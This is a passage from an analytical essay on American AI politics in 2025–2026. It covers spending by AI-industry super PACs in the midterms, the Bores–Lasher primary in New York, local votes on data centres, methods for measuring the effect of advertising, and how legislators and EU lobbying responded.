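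The parties' conduct around the November 2026 elections supports both expectations. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere campaigned on unease about data centres, while the industry's largest donors gave mainly to Republicans. After the Democrats' victory, Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, said the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". If Republicans respond by defending the companies, voters will get the clear, opposing cues assumed in the worked example.

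Yet candidates from both parties called for a pause in data-centre construction, according to Reuters, and 43% of Republican voters supported limits on construction. Miller and colleagues also quote Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, who said that the party's message about beating China had failed with voters. A party that believes its position lost votes has a reason to change it. But neither Joynes nor Casar is neutral, and national conditions strongly favoured Democrats, so their victory doesn't show that voters split over AI.

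Republican voters' support for regulation is the best evidence against a rapid partisan split. After Trump had argued for light rules for well over a year, 61% of Republicans told Reuters they wanted stricter ones, and a third of Republicans said his administration was not taking the risks seriously enough. His cue may still have reduced Republican support, which might otherwise have been closer to the Democrats' 80%.

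For now, a sharp division over AI companies and the administration's record therefore looks more likely than one over whether advanced models need safety tests. A change of president would help show how deep that division is. If confidence in AI regulation reverses again under the next Democratic president, as it did between 2024 and 2026, people will have been judging whoever is in charge. A gap over companies that persists under that president would make AI more like climate change, where Democrats remained the more worried party under presidents of both parties.

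## The American campaigns of 2025 and 2026 and what they achieved

While party leaders were still working out what to say about AI, two networks of political groups with money from the AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Much of that spending is easy to trace because American super PACs must report it, but its effect on voters and legislators is much harder to determine.

### Who paid, and how much

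Leading the Future, a network that wants lighter AI regulation, launched in August 2025. Its affiliate American Mission supports Republicans, its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and the nonprofit Build American AI runs ads about policy. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Those three gifts total $75 million, more than the $54 million the network is known to have spent on the midterms.

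Public First, which wants stricter rules, copied this structure. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and the nonprofit Public First Action backs both PACs. By June 2026 the nonprofit had announced $80 million in donations, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. The ban restricts the network less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can pay for other work and free other donors' gifts for campaigning.

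Meta has focused on state politics. It set aside $45 million for its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a committee in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. It also joined Google in setting up California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for state legislative races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes a much smaller group on the other side, Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives founded in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. Its backers include union members, AI safety researchers, and current and former OpenAI employees.

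News stories often confuse the amounts a group has announced, received and spent, so the table lists them separately. Its middle column comes from Citation Needed, a project by the researcher Molly White that tracks contributions from the technology industry.

| Network | Announced | Industry contributions tracked by mid-2026 | Spent on the 2026 elections | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million | $75.1 million (main committee) | At least $54 million | Axios, Citation Needed, NDTV Profit |
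| Public First | $80 million | $23.3 million (its two party committees) | More than $63 million, by its own count | Jenkins, Citation Needed, NDTV Profit |
| Meta's state committees | $65 million | – | Most of $20 million by August, together with Google | Jenkins |

Announced fundraising totals are an unreliable guide to a group's strength. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). Affiliates may have held some of the difference, and donors may not yet have paid the rest. Some planned donations never arrive. Brockman planned to give a second $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees objected.

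Spending totals also differ. The two networks' figures add up to $117 million, but White's tracker puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker counts only what super PACs report spending for or against federal candidates, so it leaves out races for governor, advertisements about policy and the groups' running costs. Both totals are less than the $166 million spent by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the same elections.

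### Advertisements that left out AI

Leading the Future got its strategy and one of its strategists from Fairshake. In 2024, Fairshake attacked the crypto industry's opponents and supported its allies, usually by talking about whatever voters in the district cared about. Leading the Future planned to do the same, with advertisements on the economy or immigration that might never mention AI.

One example is its work for Chris Gober, a Republican running for an open House seat in Texas. According to the Texas Tribune, an American Mission advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior". The closest it came to mentioning AI was saying that he supported investing in technology to "defeat China". American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober in the primary, which he won. Another of its advertisements said that Jessica Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation",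 as well as support the police and make life more affordable.

These advertisements were typical. By August, the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, had collected more than 175 advertisements from AI-funded committees, and its researchers told Jenkins that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue.

An advertisement of this kind can help elect a sympathetic member of Congress without changing any voter's view of how strictly AI should be regulated. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy is "to elect kindred spirits". The experiments on persuasive messages about AI therefore provide little evidence about the advertising's main effect. Evidence on how much advertising changes votes in primaries is more relevant. Kalla and Broockman's review found an average effect of 4.5 points in those elections, though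 the estimate was also consistent with no effect.

The strategy depends on voters not learning who paid for the advertisements, and opponents had an incentive to tell them. In South Carolina's Senate race, Democrat Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline". In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia attacked AI money in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) says the industry's groups made AI more visible to voters by trying to influence the debate. If so, advertisements designed to avoid the subject of AI helped draw voters' attention to it.

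The Florida governor's race shows another weakness. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for the Republican Byron Donalds. Public First also advertised for him and praised his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws. Donalds won and came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Leading the Future's advertisements had not mentioned its cause, so they had not publicly committed him to supporting it.

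### Messages that were about AI

Issue advertising can change opinions about AI rules directly. Axios reported that Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on such ads between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, partly to criticise politicians who wanted the states to regulate AI. Because the group is a nonprofit, it does not have to name its donors, which makes it harder for viewers to discount the message.

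Campaigns can pay influencers to deliver the same argument to their followers. In an averaging model, followers would give an influencer more weight than an unfamiliar advertiser, at least until they learned about the payment. As with chatbots, a disclosure might protect followers better if it revealed the aim of the message as well as the payment.

Open letters cost almost nothing, but few voters read them. In April 2026, for example, advocacy organisations addressed one to Democratic politicians, urging them to refuse Leading the Future's support. Such a letter can still influence voters if newspapers report it or a candidate uses it against a rival, but the messenger is then the reporter or the candidate.

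### The New York primary

The most expensive contest between the two networks was the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future had chosen Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, as its first target.

It spent about $8 million against him. An early advertisement discussed AI, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Others focused on Bores's former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. That was a strong argument against him among Manhattan Democrats. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work with ICE, and pointed out that one of the company's founders had donated to Leading the Future.

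Public First spent about $15 million for Bores. Published figures for spending in his support vary depending on which groups are included. Jobs and Democracy PAC alone spent about $13 million, while Jenkins gives nearly $19 million for three AI-focused committees combined. Bores had about twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but he lost. With 85% of votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg 11%.

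Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause in building data centres, so a voter who wanted strict rules could choose either man, and Bores's loss should not be read as a defeat for AI regulation. Lasher also had the support of the governor and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people had expected him to beat Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

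The local polling does not establish what caused the result. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores was in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that a backlash then brought him close to winning. A rise from under 10% to 35% would fit that account. But Bores started as a little-known state legislator, and $15 million or more in friendly advertising or months of ordinary campaigning could also have produced the rise. To separate these causes, a pollster would need to know how support for him changed among similar voters who did not see the attacks.

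Bores lost by about four points, a margin small enough that both sides' accounts remain plausible. If the attacks moved just over two in every hundred voters from him to Lasher, they decided the race. If they instead gained him a few points through sympathy, he would have lost by more without them. Effects of either size are consistent with field experiments in primaries.

The consequences for the campaigners are clearer. OpenAI employees' anger after this race led Brockman to withdraw his second gift, which was worth three times what the attacks had cost. Ron Conway, an investor and the only named Democratic donor to the main super PAC, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not donate again. The race was an ambiguous warning to other politicians, because a legislator who writes an AI law may face $8 million in attacks but may also get twice that in support.

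### November's results

After New York, the networks mostly stayed out of close races. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had held back a large reserve. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described its July filings as a sign that the biggest spending might still be to come, but the super PAC finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

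NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won in November (85%), with two races still undecided at the time, compared with 10 of the 17 that Public First backed (59%). Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, where they would probably have won without help, so the difference is not good evidence that the industry's money worked better.

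A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. In it, candidates win 95% of safe seats and 50% of close ones, and neither network's money changes any votes.

| Network | Safe seats backed | Close seats backed | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 42 of 48 |
| B | 5 | 12 | About 11 of 17 |

These win rates are close to the real ones, even though the money in the example has no effect. A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with what forecasters expected before the group spent money. Even that could mislead, because a group with good private polling would choose candidates who were going to beat the forecasts anyway.

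In 2024, Fairshake also backed the winner in 85% of the races where it spent at least $100,000 (52 of 61). Legislators took that as proof of its power, but few people were impressed when Leading the Future achieved the same rate. By October, before the votes were counted, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Spending on safe seats can still have benefits that a group's November win rate doesn't measure. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and a group can help a newcomer there when few people know the candidates. Fox News reported, for example, that Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million for three Republican candidates in reliably Republican districts. Supporting a candidate who is certain to win may also make that person more willing to listen to the group later.

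In a strong year for Democrats, most Republicans whom either network had backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. One of Leading the Future's three "reliably Republican" candidates, Aaron Flint of Montana, also lost. The network's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, through two committees, to support Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a heavily Republican state. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had led work on state AI laws in California and Colorado and can now work on a federal one.

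Primary results had also been mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI and crypto groups had spent millions on Democratic primaries in Illinois and often lost.

### The votes on data centres

Voters had a more direct say on data centres. On 3 November, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects. Other counts differ slightly because they include different measures.

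The measures varied in strictness. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centres with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Many other places only limited the electricity a new centre could use, often to 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for a fixed period, such as 180 days. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the results don't represent the country evenly.

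They are also not a random sample of communities. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. People start measures where opposition is already strong, and a town where residents welcomed a data centre would have had no reason to hold a vote.

Mother Jones also reports a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group is not neutral, and the ratio may be too high. If it is even roughly right, money did little to change minds on an issue that residents could see from their homes. Opponents of a ballot measure are thought to have an advantage because unsure voters keep the law they know. In these votes, that caution may have helped the measures' supporters instead, because limits on data centres keep things as they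 are for someone living beside an open field.

The results show that voters will restrict the AI industry when it burdens their own town, and politicians noticed. They are poor evidence of whether voters support audits or incident reports. Neither network of AI super PACs did much to bring them about.

### What the campaigns can take credit for

Both networks claimed success after the election. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most of the results have several possible causes, some unrelated to campaign spending.

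| Result | Who might claim credit | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Bores lost his primary | Leading the Future | Lasher's endorsements and Bloomberg's $10 million |
| Wiener and Rutinel won seats | Public First | A strong year for Democrats, and their own records |
| Graham lost her race | Critics of AI money | The national swing to Democrats, and anger about data centres |
| AI mattered to more voters | Both networks, one of them unintentionally | AI incidents, local disputes and news coverage |
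| Voters wanted slightly more regulation | Public First | The same events, or sampling error |

The timing of spending can't show whether advertising changed opinion, because campaigns choose where and when to advertise. Scripps News found clusters of Leading the Future's spending in Georgia, New York and Texas, where many companies are building data centres. If opinion of AI fell in those states, the cause could be the advertising or the data centres that attracted it.

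One way to deal with this is to pair similar media markets (areas whose residents receive the same television stations), where one received advertisements and the other didn't. Researchers would measure opinion in both before and after the advertisements ran. If support for strict rules fell from 66% to 63% in the first market and rose from 65% to 66% in the second, the estimated effect would be −3 − 1 = −4 points. The change in the first market alone is only −3, which ignores the rise that would probably have happened there without the advertisements. The estimate is valid only if opinion in both markets would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so a data-centre dispute in one of them would distort it.

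Random assignment avoids that problem. Build American AI could randomly choose which markets see its advertisements first, as Rick Perry's campaign allowed researchers to do in Texas in 2006. Local disputes would then be equally likely in the markets that see the advertisements early and those that see them later. Campaigns seldom agree to this because it means leaving some promising markets until later, and they may not want the public to learn that an expensive advertisement did nothing.

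The study would also have to be large. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d².

Here p is the share who support the rule and d is the change the researchers want to detect. The two constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With p = 0.5 and a change of two points, so d = 0.02, each group needs 9,800 people. People in the same market resemble one another, so a study that assigned whole markets to each group would need even more people. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 people has little chance of detecting an effect this small.

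Interviewing the same people repeatedly reduces the sample needed, because researchers can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.6, roughly what Annenberg found on related questions, the number needed falls by 36%, to about 6,300 per group. Repeated interviews can't replace random assignment, though. People who remember an advertisement probably follow politics more closely than people who don't, and they may have been changing their minds for other reasons. The best design would randomise the advertising, interview the same people before and after it, and ask about their votes as well as their views on AI.

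The tallies by Stan, Sledge and NDTV Profit count dollars and victories but include no comparison of this kind. Citation Needed marks a group's goal as achieved when the candidate it supported wins or the candidate it opposed loses. This describes the outcome fairly, but under this rule Leading the Future achieved its goal in New York even if its advertisements gained Bores votes.

The case that the campaigns had an effect is strongest in open primaries such as Gober's, where voters knew little about the candidates and one group paid for much of what they saw. It is weakest for national opinion on AI rules. Most of the advertising did not discuss AI, and support for regulation hardly changed during the year the money arrived.

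### What legislators seem to have concluded

The clearest vote in Congress on state AI laws came before any of this spending. In July 2025, before Leading the Future existed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The Cobb County Courier attributes the vote partly to opposition from state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors. The moratorium would also have denied states that passed AI laws access to $500 million in federal money. Senators who voted against it were siding with public opinion, but they were also protecting their states' powers and budgets.

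In early 2026, Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Los Angeles Times that legislators from both parties were scared that AI companies would copy Fairshake's success. After the election, Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective said members would fear being "on the wrong side of voters" more than they feared the industry's spending. Both men want stricter rules, and neither speaks for Congress.

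Legislators' actions since then suggest that Jacquez has a point. A cross-party group of House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). According to Keith, Fiefia told an audience in December that he would bring back his Utah safety bill, which the White House had opposed. Even candidates whom Leading the Future helped now call for safeguards. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, said AI could cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids".

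Federal proposals to override state laws have also become weaker, from the ten-year moratorium of 2025 to the three-year limit reported in June 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Lori Trahan switched to floor preemption on 19 November, just over two weeks after the election, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Public opposition could explain these changes, but so could the change of control in the House, which left Trahan with less need to satisfy Republicans.

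The industry can still stop a bill more easily than its critics can pass one. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, also said AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes". A network that wants a weaker law, or none, needs the support of only 41 senators. Friendly members in safe seats can help with that even if they persuade no voters. The network says it will keep spending in the 2028 elections, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch story.

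### The contrast with the European Union

In the European Union, lobbying over AI has taken place mostly inside institutions. The European Commission drafts laws, and the European Parliament and the national governments then amend them and must agree on a text. A company can therefore try to change a rule by persuading the officials who write it, the members of the Parliament who negotiate it or the government of one large country. Most members of the Parliament win their seats through party lists, so an expensive campaign against one legislator who wrote an AI law, like the one against Bores, would do less to keep that person from winning a seat.

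This makes public opinion less central to European campaigns. To study them, researchers can compare successive drafts of a law with what companies asked for, and check when officials met the companies' lobbyists, rather than look at advertisements and election results. A match in wording wouldn't prove that lobbying caused a change, because the officials might have made it without being asked.

OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to an analysis by the campaign-finance group Issue One, cited by Michigan Public. That is nearly two-thirds of what AI super PACs spent on federal races over the whole election cycle, and the companies can spend that much every year, whether or not there is an election.
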